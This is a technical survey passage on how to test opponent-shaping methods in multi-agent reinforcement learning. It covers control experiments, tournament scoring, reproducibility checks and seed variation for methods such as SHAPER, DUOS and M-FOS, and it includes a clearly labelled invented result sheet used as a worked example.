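With an ordinary naive learner, the tester compares policies before and after each update. With a co-player that adapts within an episode, there is no update at which to make this comparison, and a single episode serves as the whole trial. The episode has to be long enough for the co-player to work out what its partner is doing and change its behaviour, and for the shaper to benefit from the change. Because the episode and the trial end together, the shaper's incentive to defect at the end of an episode coincides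 with its incentive to defect at the end of a trial.

Some controls become easier. Clearing the record produces a fresh co-player without retraining. A tester can also copy the record at step 50 and continue it twice, once with the shaper and once with a different partner. The two co-players are identical up to that point, so any average difference in their later behaviour must come from the partners' moves.

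It is harder to decide which changes in behavior count as learning, because tit-for-tat also responds to the record of past moves. One test is to give the co-player two records that begin differently but end in the same ten moves. Tit-for-tat responds identically to both, but a co-player that has drawn conclusions about its partner from the opening moves may respond differently.

This test isn't sufficient, because a player that defects forever after one betrayal would also respond differently to the two records, and its rule is as fixed as tit-for-tat's. The tester should therefore also pair the co-player with partners it never met in training and check whether it finds a good reply to each. A co-player that does is learning in a useful sense, even though its parameters stay the same.

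If a shaper can steer such a co-player, the influence may also disappear when the record is cleared. A parameter update, by contrast, carries over to the co-player's next partner. Researchers should state which kind of influence their tests measure, since a shaper has much less to gain from an agent that loses its record after each conversation.

### The environments compared

The last column of the table distinguishes evidence about a co-player's changing behaviour from evidence about reward or joint success.

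| Environment | Players | What an agent sees | Horizon | Co-players | Influence on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanUp-lite | 2 | Whole board | 64 steps; 100 or 5 episodes per trial | Naive learners, or a mix of naive learners and shapers | Partly measured, through cleaning and zapping during a trial |
| Negotiation game | 2 | Both players' values | 16 rounds | Trained or scripted agents that no longer learn | Not tested; inferred from reward |
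| Commons Harvest | 7 | Local view in pixels | Several hundred steps | Four copies of the agent and two exploiters | Not tested; inferred from reward |
| InvestESG | 5 companies, 3 investors | Full state, in the formal model | 100 years | Agents learning at the same time | Inferred from total wealth, spending and risk |
| Manitokan task | 2 | 3×3 cells | Up to 150 steps | Usually agents with the same learning rule | Inferred from joint success |
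| 2×2 games between language models | 2 | Last joint action; the shaper also sees outcome counts | 20 rounds; 5 episodes per trial | A language model that updates by PPO | Inferred from rewards and outcomes, with a naive pair as baseline |
| In-context co-players (Weis and colleagues) | 2 | Record of the episode so far | One episode | A sequence model with fixed parameters | Inferred from a new agent's success at extortion |

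## Controls that show whether the co-player's learning was influenced

The controls below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The naive-learner and scripted-player controls don't need a trained shaper, so a tester can use them to check the environment before training one. The freezing and stopping tests reuse a trained shaper, while the memory tests usually require training another.

All of these controls compare co-players, so the tester should decide in advance how to measure a co-player's policy. If the game is too large for the policy to be listed in full, the tester should freeze copies of the co-players from every condition and have each copy play with the same scripted partner.

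### Two naive learners together

An outcome can't be attributed to a shaper if ordinary learners reach it without one. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, pairs of naive learners earned 1.00 each per round in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection, with no variation between runs. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 and the remaining naive learner earned 0.10. The game was therefore a real dilemma for these learners, and the shaper's presence changed the outcome.

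An average can hide which outcomes naive pairs reach. In the same paper's Stag Hunt, naive pairs averaged 1.30 because nine runs in ten ended with both players hunting hare. A tester who ran only five pairs would have had a 59% chance of missing the better outcome, and might have concluded that naive learners can't reach it. In Chicken, the naive players averaged 2.00, although each run settled near 1 for one player and 3 for the other. Papers should report how many runs reached each outcome.

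If the naive learner changes as much when paired with another naive learner as it does with the suspected shaper, the result is evidence against shaping. Lee and colleagues called their Coin Game check of Reciprocator uninformative because of a control run of this kind.

The baseline also has to use the same payoffs as the main test. One game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* gives the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation. The matching baseline gives one of the two naive learners the same bonus, because the bonus alone might change what the pair learns.

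### A fresh learner beside a fixed expert

Two beginners learn at the same pace, but a fully trained shaper has a head start when it plays with a beginner. To find out how much of the shaper's score comes from this head start, Khan and colleagues took one agent from a fully trained pair of naive learners, fixed its policy, and trained a new learner alongside it. The fixed agent has learned the game but was never trained to influence another agent. The table gives rewards per episode, and the lower two rows list the new learner's reward second.

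| Pairing | Coin Game | IPD in the Matrix | IMP in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | -0.10, 0.10 |
| Fixed expert and fresh learner | 0.70, -0.30 | 6.33, 6.96 | -0.17, 0.17 |
| SHAPER and fresh learner | 4.63, -3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, -0.14 |

In the Coin Game, SHAPER earns 4.16 more than a naive learner does in a naive pair, and the expert's experience accounts for only 0.23 of that difference. In IPD in the Matrix, the difference is 16.88, and the expert's experience accounts for 0.77. The Coin Game figures are less certain because the fresh learner's median (1.48) is higher than the expert's (0.07), though SHAPER's median (3.46) is still far above the expert's.

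In IMP in the Matrix, the expert loses to the beginner, as expected, because its policy is fixed and any predictable player can be beaten in this game. Experience therefore doesn't explain SHAPER's small gain there. Chance differences might explain it, since two naive learners also finished 0.10 away from a draw.

If the expert had scored as well as SHAPER, SHAPER's score would not have been evidence of shaping. But the expert may be too weak a comparison. It was trained by PPO alongside another naive learner, while SHAPER was trained on the Coin Game for 3,000 generations of 4,000 candidates each. A stricter test would train an agent with SHAPER's network, training method and budget, but only against co-players that never learn. That agent could become just as quick and greedy as SHAPER, but it would have no incentive to influence a co-player's learning.

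### Competence counts and scripted players

A tester can tell whether the co-player ever learned to play by counting the coins or tokens it collects and comparing the count with a baseline, such as the count for a learner trained beside a stationary partner or for a scripted greedy player. The tester can't tell this from rewards.

The scripted players help explain why a co-player collects few coins. If it collects few with both a greedy script and the shaper, the environment lets any fast player keep coins from a beginner, and a shaper's score there is weak evidence of shaping. If it collects few only with the shaper, the shaper may be suppressing its learning. Suppression is still an influence, but it isn't teaching, and it rules out the claim that the co-player learned to cooperate.

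Comparing the shaper's reward with the greedy player's is also useful, because a shaper that can't earn more against the same learners has no advantage that requires shaping. In a matrix game, where no player can deprive another of moves, constant defection and tit-for-tat can replace the greedy player.

Papers that use counts as evidence of co-player learning should report those counts. Khan and colleagues write that the number of coins collected in their "in the Matrix" games shows that co-players learn alongside trained agents, but the table they cite for this lists rewards, not coin counts.

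### Freezing the shaper

A shaper may pass all these checks because its final policy happens to be a good one, whatever it did earlier in the trial. Lee and colleagues tested this for DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma. They recorded complete trials of 50 matches against a naive learner, then ran the same learner again from the same starting policy. This time its partner used DUOS's final policy, unchanged, from the first match. (A sentence in the main text could suggest that they froze DUOS after the first match, but the caption to the detailed results specifies the policy from match 50.)

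| Measure | DUOS changes its policy | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole trial | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole trial | 0.90 | 1.15 |

This is strong evidence because DUOS plays the same policy in the last match of both versions. Both learners face the same partner in that match, so they must have different policies by then. They started with the same policy and used the same learning rule, so the difference comes from how DUOS played in the earlier matches.

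The gap is far too large to be due to chance. It had the same sign for all five trained versions of DUOS, with 128 trials each, and its 95% interval is 75 to 82 percentage points. By the end, DUOS cooperates in only 16.4% of rounds, so a beginner that plays against this final policy from the start learns to defect.

The experiment doesn't show that DUOS needs to change its policy to do well, because its final policy is a poor choice of fixed policy. DUOS reaches that policy when the learner is already cooperative and easy to exploit. A fixed policy chosen to get a new learner to cooperate would do better. With these payoffs, a learner can secure 1 per round by always defecting, so a learner that has fully adapted to a fixed policy will earn at least that. The fixed policy can then earn at most 4.33 per round, which requires both players to cooperate in a third of the rounds and the learner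 to cooperate alone in the rest. DUOS averages 3.96, so a fixed policy might match it in principle, although it would have to get the learner to cooperate quickly. Training the best fixed policy against the same learners would show whether it can match DUOS.

DUOS might also follow much the same schedule with every naive learner, whatever the learner does. To check this, a tester can record DUOS's policies from one trial and replay them in order against a learner with a different starting policy. If the replay works equally well, DUOS doesn't need to respond to its co-player to influence it.

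Lee and colleagues ran the freezing test only in the prisoner's dilemma and only against a naive learner, so the results don't support claims about DUOS in other games. In the Coin Game, the DUOS rule amounts to ordinary learning, so there may be no such effect.

An agent can shape its co-players even if freezing its policy changes nothing. The agent in The Good Shepherd, for example, steers learners with a policy that is already fixed. Testing such an agent requires replacing it with a different partner and comparing what the co-players learn.

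Balaguer and colleagues did this in a game where the score depends directly on the co-players' behaviour. Four participants each decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the trained agent divides it among them. Its score is the participants' average welfare. Since it must pay out the whole fund, their total welfare is

$$\text{total money at the start}+0.6\times\text{total contributions}.$$

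The agent can therefore raise its score only by getting people to contribute more. Its fixed rule for dividing the fund beat four alternatives, including equal shares and shares proportional to contributions, with both simulated learners and people. The people played in 236 groups, for ten rounds with each rule.

Many participants dropped out of the experiment with people, which weakens its results. Random contributions replaced theirs, and Balaguer and colleagues excluded these replacements, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis. But the people who remained had still played alongside random partners. People might also have understood a rule at once instead of learning from its effects, so the change in contributions over the ten rounds is better evidence of learning than the average contribution.

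### Stopping the co-player's learning

Replacing the shaper shows whether it influences the co-player. To test whether the shaper responds to the co-player's learning, experimenters can stop that learning partway through a trial. A shaper that follows a fixed routine will continue as before, although it could earn more by exploiting the co-player's frozen policy.

Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER in the sampled prisoner's dilemma against co-players that had stopped learning. SHAPER averaged -0.8 per step with context and -1.25 without it. It moved towards mutual defection with co-players that were stuck defecting, and defected against those that were stuck cooperating. The Good Shepherd, which had never trained against stopped learners, kept playing its shaping strategy.

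However, SHAPER did not fully exploit the co-player, which averaged -2.0, so the pair's joint reward was -2.8. Joint reward is -2 when both cooperate, -4 when both defect and -3 otherwise, so both must have cooperated on at least a fifth of the steps. Some of the stopped co-players may have reciprocated, which could have made cooperating with them sensible. The co-player's policy is a short table of probabilities, so a tester can calculate the best reply exactly and report how close the shaper came to it.

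Passing this test is evidence that a shaper adapts to its co-player, but not that it influences the co-player's learning, since any agent that can identify and exploit a fixed partner could pass. Failing is evidence against the shaper tracking this learning, but doesn't show whether the shaper influences it.

SHAPER also ends up exploiting learners that never stop, so the tester should compare any move towards defection with what happens in the same trial when learning continues. They should also vary the stopping point, perhaps using 2, 20 and 50 episodes, and check that the shaper's change in behaviour shifts with it. Stopping at episode 0 is especially useful because if the shaper scores just as well against co-players that never learn, its score doesn't depend on their learning.

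*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports that shapers spent longer winning over less cooperative co-players, which is another sign of adaptation. The co-players initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But each shaper trained against only one kind of co-player, so it could have learned a fixed schedule suited to that kind. Pairing one shaper with all three kinds would test whether it adapts to its co-player or follows a fixed schedule.

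### Removing context or history

To test a paper's claim that a shaper uses memory, researchers can clear the memory after every episode, which removes context, or after every step, which also removes history.

The tester also has to choose between clearing a trained shaper's memory after every episode and training a new shaper without memory of earlier episodes. A trained shaper whose memory is cleared acts as if each episode were the first of the trial, so its score may fall even if another policy could have done well without that memory. A new shaper could learn such a policy. It should also be tested against a few fixed partners, because a low score may only mean that training failed.

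Khan and colleagues conclude that shaping needs both history and context, but their tests of SHAPER remove only context. Comparing SHAPER with the memoryless Good Shepherd doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the Good Shepherd's network is also different and smaller, with 416 parameters to SHAPER's 1,104 in matrix games. To remove history alone, a tester could let the shaper update its memory only between episodes and hold it constant within each episode. The tester would also have to omit the previous move from the observation.

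Episode length affects the result, as the Matching Pennies experiment showed, because the shaper can use history in place of context when an episode is long. If the score stays the same without context, there is no evidence that the shaper needs to follow its co-player from one episode to the next. The shaper may still influence the co-player through a policy that reciprocates within each episode.

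*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether added memory alone is enough for effective shaping by giving one learner in a naive pair a summary of all the moves in the current episode. The paper reports that it is not, so the shaper's advantage doesn't come just from seeing more of the game.

In this comparison, the shaper still differs from that learner in two ways. Its summary covers the whole trial, and it updates only when the trial ends. Testing two more agents would separate the effects of these two differences. One is a naive learner that sees the whole trial's summary but still updates after each episode, and the other is a shaper that updates after the trial but sees no summary.

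### Working through a result sheet

Suppose a paper claims that its shaper follows naive learners' progress in the Coin Game and uses this to teach them to leave the shaper's coins alone. The invented results below are averages over 30 fresh co-players, with rewards per episode measured at the end of the trial. The own-coin rate is measured by having frozen copies of the co-player play with a partner that never moves, and it varies by about 0.03 by chance.

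| Condition | Partner's reward | Co-player's reward | Co-player's coins | Co-player's own-coin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 5.0 | -1.0 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Another naive learner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Fixed expert | 2.0 | -2.0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Scripted greedy player | 3.2 | -3.0 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Shaper's final policy throughout | 4.6 | -1.0 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Shaper, co-player stopped early | 2.0 | -1.0 | 5 | 0.50 |
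| Greedy player, same stopped co-players | 3.0 | -3.0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Shaper retrained without context | 4.9 | -1.0 | 5 | 0.79 |
| Shaper retrained without any memory | 3.3 | -3.0 | 5 | 0.53 |

Two naive learners trained together show no preference for their own coins, so naive learning alone does not explain the rate of 0.80. This control is therefore consistent with the claim that the co-player's learning was influenced.

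**Fixed expert.** The claim survives, but experience alone is worth 2 of the shaper's 5 points. The expert's co-player still ignores colour.

**Competence.** In this example, a learner collects 6 coins beside a stationary partner and 5 beside either the shaper or the greedy player, so the shaper isn't preventing its co-player from collecting coins. The greedy player earns 3.2 without teaching its co-player anything, which makes the shaper's reward less impressive than it first seemed, but the difference in own-coin rate remains.

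Freezing the shaper's final policy and using it from the first episode works almost as well, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.76 could be chance. The results therefore don't support the claim that the shaper needs to change its policy during the trial. They still support the claim that it influences the co-players' learning, because the same learners reach only about 0.50 with the other partners.

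In the stopped-learner control, the shaper would earn more by taking every coin it can reach once the co-player stops learning. It earns one point less than the greedy player does against the same co-players, so it is evidently still passing up coins to teach them. This contradicts the claim that the shaper follows the co-player's progress, at least in this control.

Losing context reduces the shaper's reward by almost nothing, which fits the freezing and stopping results. Without any memory, the shaper earns about as much as the greedy player, and its co-player stops preferring its own coins. The shaper therefore needs to remember what happened earlier in the episode, probably so that it can respond to a defection.

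The paper can keep its claim that the shaper taught naive learners to prefer their own coins, but it should describe the method as a fixed policy that reciprocates within each episode.

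## Comparing methods by tournament and reproducing published results

Controls show whether one shaper influences its co-players. To compare several shapers, researchers often run a round-robin tournament, in which every method plays every other. Lee and colleagues ran five, one per game, with five to nine entrants each. They designed one of the entrants, DUOS, and their preprint is still under review. But they reported the outcome of every pairing, so readers can recalculate the rankings under other rules.

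### Mean reward and margin of victory

A method's score in these tournaments is its mean reward per round, with every opponent weighted equally. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma, although six of its eight opponents outscored it in their pairings with it. The table gives the top four methods. The margin is a method's reward minus its opponent's, averaged over the eight pairings.

| Method | Mean reward | Rank | Opponents outscored | Average margin |
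|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.33 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.03 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3 | 5 of 8 | 0.34 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 0.56 |

M-FOS outscored each opponent it played but came fourth overall. It beat SHAPER by 1.42 to 1.35, when mutual defection would have given each of them 1. DUOS lost to LOLA by 2.58 to 2.76 but still scored far more than M-FOS did in beating SHAPER. Lee and colleagues compare this with Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent.

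In Stag Hunt the reverse happened. DUOS outscored all six opponents but came fifth, because the other methods coordinated on the stag more often.

Mean reward is the better measure of how well an agent serves its own interests. Ranking by margin favours agents that reduce their opponents' rewards, even when this lowers their own, so it is a reasonable measure of exploitation. In a zero-sum game, the two measures rank agents in the same order. Counting wins can still produce a different order, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. In Matching Pennies, DUOS beat all six opponents, one of them by 0.004 a round, but ranked below SHAPER on mean reward because SHAPER, despite losing to DUOS, won by more against other opponents.

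### How the field decides the ranking

A method's mean score in a tournament depends on which opponents are included. Lee and colleagues first scored the Chicken tournament with six entrants and later added SHAPER, and they report the results with and without it.

| Method | Score without SHAPER | Reward against SHAPER | Score with SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 (1st) | 0.07 | 1.52 (3rd) |
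| LOLA | 1.78 (2nd) | 0.06 | 1.49 (4th) |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3rd) | 0.82 | 1.56 (1st) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (4th) | 0.98 | 1.53 (2nd) |
| POLA | 1.60 (5th) | 0.03 | 1.34 (6th) |
| M-FOS | 1.60 (6th) | 0.06 | 1.34 (7th) |
| SHAPER | – | – | 1.35 (5th) |

The six original entrants played each other exactly as before, and only the new pairing changed their scores. If a method averaged $s$ against five opponents and earns $x$ against the sixth, its new score is

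$$\frac{5s+x}{6}.$$

DUOS therefore lost 0.29 and the naive learner only 0.11, which was enough to reverse their order.

SHAPER goes straight almost every time. An opponent that also goes straight crashes and gets 0, while one that swerves gets 1. The naive learner learned to swerve, so it earned 0.98 and SHAPER earned 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. The naive learner rose to second place by swerving against SHAPER, and SHAPER came fifth because most other entrants did not swerve.

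The top three scores are also very close when the tournament includes SHAPER. An earlier version of DUOS, which had not trained against opponents designed to exploit it, scored 0.01 higher than the final version and would have come second.

A method can raise its score and still fall in the ranking. DUOS originally played Chicken with a rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. When Lee and colleagues substituted a rule trained on Chicken, DUOS's score in the field without SHAPER rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank dropped from first to third. The new rule yields to opponents that go straight, which raised M-FOS's score from 1.60 to 2.31 and POLA's from 1.60 to 2.20. The new rule was also much easier to exploit.

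DUOS's first place in the prisoner's dilemma depends less on which opponents are included. DUOS earned nearly a quarter of its total reward against the naive learner, but without that opponent it would still lead LOLA by 1.93 to 1.83. Reciprocator would rise the most, from seventh place to a tie with SHAPER for third.

Zhou and colleagues, who designed Reciprocator, had earlier run a round-robin on the exact prisoner's dilemma. They entered Reciprocator, M-FOS, LOLA, a naive learner and M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy and then learns normally. M-FOS came first with an average of -0.89, and Reciprocator came second with -1.05. These averages include self-play, but the order is the same without it. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS came fourth and Reciprocator seventh.

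The different fields of entrants can't fully explain this, because the two methods also behaved differently against each other. In Zhou and colleagues' tournament they cooperated almost throughout, with M-FOS earning -0.98 and Reciprocator -1.06. In the later tournament, M-FOS clearly exploited Reciprocator, earning 2.61 to its 1.55. The tournaments differed in payoffs, length of play and training, so a result for a pair of methods may hold only for the versions and format tested.

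A tester can find out how much the ranking depends on the choice of entrants by removing each one in turn and recalculating. This requires no new games if the results for every pairing are available. Removing similar entrants together is also useful. The prisoner's dilemma tournament includes two versions of M-FOS, so a poor result against that design counts twice in an opponent's score.

### Combining games with different payoffs

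To produce an overall ranking, Lee and colleagues rescale the scores in each game so that the best entrant gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$n=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}} .$$

They then average $n$ over the games. DUOS comes first with 0.815, followed by SHAPER with 0.713 and M-FOS with 0.614. Only the four methods that played all five games have an overall rank.

Rescaling makes a method's score depend on the other entrants in a second way, because they set both ends of the scale. When SHAPER joined in Chicken, the naive learner's reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its normalised score rose from 0.20 to 0.87.

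Normalisation also magnifies small differences in games where the entrants finish close together. The gap between first and last place is 0.22 points a round in Chicken and 0.92 in Stag Hunt. A lead of 0.1 points a round therefore becomes about 0.46 on the normalised scale in Chicken and 0.11 in Stag Hunt.

DUOS's overall lead over SHAPER depends on the normalised scores in Chicken, where SHAPER gets 0.03 although its reward is only about 0.2 below the winner's. Averaged over the other four games, SHAPER would lead DUOS by 0.88 to 0.81. Lee and colleagues' intervals for the overall scores (0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS and 0.64 to 0.78 for SHAPER) reflect variation between training runs, not the choice of games or entrants.

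Fixed reference points would avoid part of the problem. In Chicken, a tester could score a crash on every step as 0 and mutual swerving as 1, regardless of which methods take part. SHAPER would then score 0.45 and Reciprocator 0.52, which gives a better idea of how close they were. The underlying rewards would still depend on the opponents, however.

### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's result against its own copy shows what might happen if many people used the same method. Lee and colleagues leave self-play out of the tournament scores and rank the methods on it separately. DUOS comes first among the entrants in self-play too, and SHAPER comes last of the five methods ranked.

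Training explains at least part of DUOS's lead. In its first training stage, 40% of the weight went to self-play, and each copy received credit for the average of both copies' rewards. The M-FOS entrant had trained only against naive learners. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS with its designers' self-play curriculum instead, it averaged 2.99 with its partner in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly above DUOS's 2.93. They left this version out of the tournament, so DUOS's first place depends partly on which version of M-FOS they entered.

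Two copies of an agent from one training run may share habits that a separately trained agent lacks. Lee and colleagues therefore also paired DUOS agents from different runs and found similar cooperation.

Khan and colleagues ran a small cross-play test in IPD in the Matrix, the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. After training against naive learners, each shaper played the other shapers for a single trial. The table shows the row agent's reward per episode, averaged over five seeds.

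| Agent | With SHAPER | With Good Shepherd | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

SHAPER earns almost four times as much with the Good Shepherd as with M-FOS, so a single average would be a poor guide to how it will do with a new partner. SHAPER and the Good Shepherd earn 48.84 together, more than SHAPER earned with a naive learner. The Good Shepherd and M-FOS earn 3.26 together, well below the 11.12 that two naive learners get.

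The order of the two lower-ranked methods depends on whether self-play is included. Averaged over all three columns, M-FOS scores 7.56 and the Good Shepherd 7.38, but without self-play the Good Shepherd leads by 11.07 to 3.22.

The Good Shepherd scored exactly 0 on every seed when paired with a copy of itself. Players in this game earn nothing until they interact, so the two copies probably never did. Khan and colleagues don't explain the result. The agent may have learned to rely on naive learners to start each interaction, and counting the interactions per episode would test this.

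No agent in this test updates its parameters, although SHAPER and M-FOS can still adapt through memory. The scores therefore measure how well the agents perform together after training and are not evidence that SHAPER can shape another shaper's learning.

### Unequal access and preparation

The entrants in Lee and colleagues' tournaments have different information, and the differences go beyond those between M-FOS, LOLA and SHAPER described in the section on matrix games. DUOS, like SHAPER, has no access to the opponent's policy or payoffs. Reciprocator has access to both, and for each update it plays 2,048 unscored practice matches, or about 41,000 rounds, compared with the 20 rounds that DUOS learns from.

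This makes DUOS's win in the prisoner's dilemma more impressive, since several of the methods it beat had better information.

DUOS had an advantage in preparation. LOLA, POLA, Reciprocator and the naive learner start learning when the tournament begins, whereas DUOS, M-FOS and SHAPER train beforehand. DUOS trained against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and opponents built to exploit it, while M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners. Their poor results against other shapers may come from this narrow training more than from their designs. Retraining all three methods on the same mixture of opponents would test this.

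### Reproducing the entrants

A tournament compares implementations, so a method can lose because its implementation is faulty. Lee and colleagues therefore checked most of their implementations against published results before the tournaments, and wrote down nearly all the conditions for passing in advance. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which failed these checks.

The attempt to reproduce LOQA required two of three training runs, each with a different random seed, to learn a policy resembling tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. One run succeeded with the settings in the LOQA paper, and none of three succeeded with the settings in the released code.

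Three runs are too few to establish a success rate. A method that works 90% of the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at most once in three runs, so LOQA is probably less reliable than that in this implementation. A method that works two-thirds of the time would have a 26% chance of succeeding at most once.

The original result does not rule out such a failure. Aghajohari and colleagues show the policy of a LOQA agent but do not say how many runs produced similar policies. The figure's caption gives 7,000 training iterations, while the text gives 4,500. The difference could matter because they also observed that long training can make the policy worse. Once the agents cooperate in every game, they no longer practise retaliation and become less likely to punish a defection. A run could therefore pass a test for tit-for-tat at one point in training and fail it later.

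Advantage Alignment failed more completely. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports, from an average over ten seeds, that its agents consistently learn a policy like tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues found no released code for this experiment and rebuilt it, but none of their six runs passed. If the method worked on half of all seeds, six failures in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Either the rebuilt version differs from the original in some important way, or the original result is fragile.

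The published description leaves several choices open. It doesn't give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues used those from LOLA for three runs and added 1.5 to every payoff for the other three. Adding a constant should barely affect this method, which learns from how much better than expected each action turned out. Multiplying the payoffs would have been more useful, because doubling them doubles the ordinary learning term and quadruples the shaping term. A reproduction with the wrong scale could therefore shape far too weakly or too strongly. The description is also unclear about memory, since the text describes a recurrent network that reads the full history, while the figure's caption refers to a game with one step of history.

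The two exclusions are not independent evidence. Lee and colleagues built their implementation of Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code, so a fault in that code, or in how they ran it, could have caused both failures.

These failures are a good reason not to rely on the two prisoner's dilemma results until someone reproduces them. They are much weaker evidence against Advantage Alignment in the negotiation game and Commons Harvest, which Lee and colleagues did not test. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* has since applied the method to language models, but this doesn't reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result. Releasing the exact code, payoffs, and outcome of every run for either method could help settle the matter.

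*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) cites performance in complex settings and modest computing requirements as its reasons for choosing the method. Neither reason depends on the small prisoner's dilemma experiment.

Disagreement between papers and their code was common among the other methods too.

| Method and game | In the paper | In the released code | Result of the check |
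|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator, prisoner's dilemma | One formula for the extra reward | A different calculation | Shaping on 0 of 8 seeds with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the code |
| M-FOS, Matching Pennies | Learning rate 0.0002 | Learning rate 0.002 | Reward of 0.134 with the paper's rate, 0.194 with the code's (published: 0.20) |
| SHAPER, prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 generations, learning rate 0.01 | 1,000 generations, learning rate 0.1 | Narrowly failed with the code's settings |

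A researcher who had only the Reciprocator paper would have concluded that the method doesn't work. Failing to reproduce a result from a written description is therefore weak evidence against a method until someone has also run the original code.

A reproduction can also miss the published result by scoring well above it. To pass Lee and colleagues' test in the Coin Game, M-FOS had to earn at least 33.2 over a trial and its naive co-player no more than -18.5, about three quarters of the published figures. Two of three runs passed, but M-FOS's average return was so far above the original (70.89 against 44.26) that they flagged it as stronger than published.

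The reproduced agents may also have behaved differently from the originals. The sum of the two players' rewards is positive when they collect more matching coins than non-matching ones. It was about 20 in the original result and -4 in the reproduction, so only the original pair showed some preference for matching coins. A check that just requires a minimum score can't detect such a change. A better check would set a range for both players' rewards and also compare the own-coin rate.

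Excluding LOQA and Advantage Alignment was sensible, since broken implementations would have given the other entrants easy points. But both methods aim at reciprocity, so excluding them left fewer partners that reward cooperation. The tournaments can't show where DUOS would rank if working versions were included. The DUOS implementation wasn't checked against earlier published results, because there were none to reproduce.

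### Spread over seeds

An average over runs can hide the fact that a method sometimes fails. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS with its self-play curriculum in the Coin Game and obtained returns of 29.95, 25.98 and -3.48 from three runs. The average return of 17.48 converts to a reward of 0.073 per rewarded step, close to the 0.075 of the DUOS version trained for self-play. The two methods look equal only because the third M-FOS run failed; the other two each earned well over 0.1 per rewarded step.

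Khan and colleagues report both means and medians over 100 seeds, and the choice between them changes some conclusions. The table shows the shaper's reward per episode against a naive learner.

| Game | SHAPER: mean, median | M-FOS: mean, median | Good Shepherd: mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 4.63, 3.46 | 3.13, 3.19 | 5.44, 4.48 |
| IPD in the Matrix | 22.44, 22.29 | 15.49, 10.47 | 16.16, 15.24 |
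| IMP in the Matrix | 0.14, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.00, 0.00 |

SHAPER leads in IPD in the Matrix on both means and medians. In the Coin Game, its lead over M-FOS shrinks from 1.50 on means to 0.27 on medians. In IMP in the Matrix, SHAPER is ahead on means but M-FOS is ahead on medians, so the data don't support ranking one above the other.

M-FOS's mean score in IPD in the Matrix is well above its median, which usually means that a few scores were very high. But the standard deviations are inconsistent, as noted earlier, so only the individual scores could show how the runs varied.

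The interpretation of results across seeds also depends on what each seed changes. Khan and colleagues evaluated fixed shapers against newly initialised co-players. Training one shaper in the grid world took five days, so 100 separate training runs would have taken 500 days on one machine. The 100 seeds are therefore probably 100 co-players facing far fewer trained shapers. If so, the results show how consistently a given SHAPER agent performs, but not how often training produces a good one.

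Lee and colleagues report training runs and trials separately. They use three or five training runs for each method that trains beforehand, and play 128 trials for each pairing of runs in the matrix games. More trials make each trained agent's score more precise, but three runs give little information about how often training fails. If training fails one time in five, all three runs will succeed about half the time. Papers should list the result of every training run, which takes only one line for three runs.

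## What a richer test environment would need to show

A richer environment is useful only if it closes a gap that simpler ones leave open. Making an environment larger closes very few of these gaps by itself. The table lists a proposed pass criterion for each gap. Testers can choose other thresholds but should set them before seeing any results.

| Requirement | Pass criterion | Why a larger map isn't enough |
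|---|---|---|
| Cooperation takes many steps and leaves no trace in the current state | Given one observation, a classifier guesses whether the partner cooperated in the last round with at most 55% accuracy, where chance is 50% | Clues such as a reappearing coin become rarer on a larger board but also more reliable |
| Success requires memory | With the same training budget, a memoryless agent achieves at most a quarter of the recurrent agent's gain over a naive learner | An agent can learn a fixed layout of any size during training |
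| The co-player can learn whatever the shaper does | Beside a partner trained to hold it back, the co-player reaches 80% of the competence it reaches alone | An expert's head start may grow when a beginner has further to travel |
| The effect extends to unfamiliar learners | The effect on learning rules absent from training is at least half the effect on familiar ones | A learner keeps the same update rule on any map |
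| More than two players | The game is a dilemma at every group size, and the tester can measure each co-player's change separately | Players with more room may split into pairs or avoid one another |
| Unequal interests | Pairs that share a standard of fairness score at least 0.8 out of 1, and at least one mixed pair scores below 0.5 | The payoffs stay symmetric |

### Memory and unfamiliar learners

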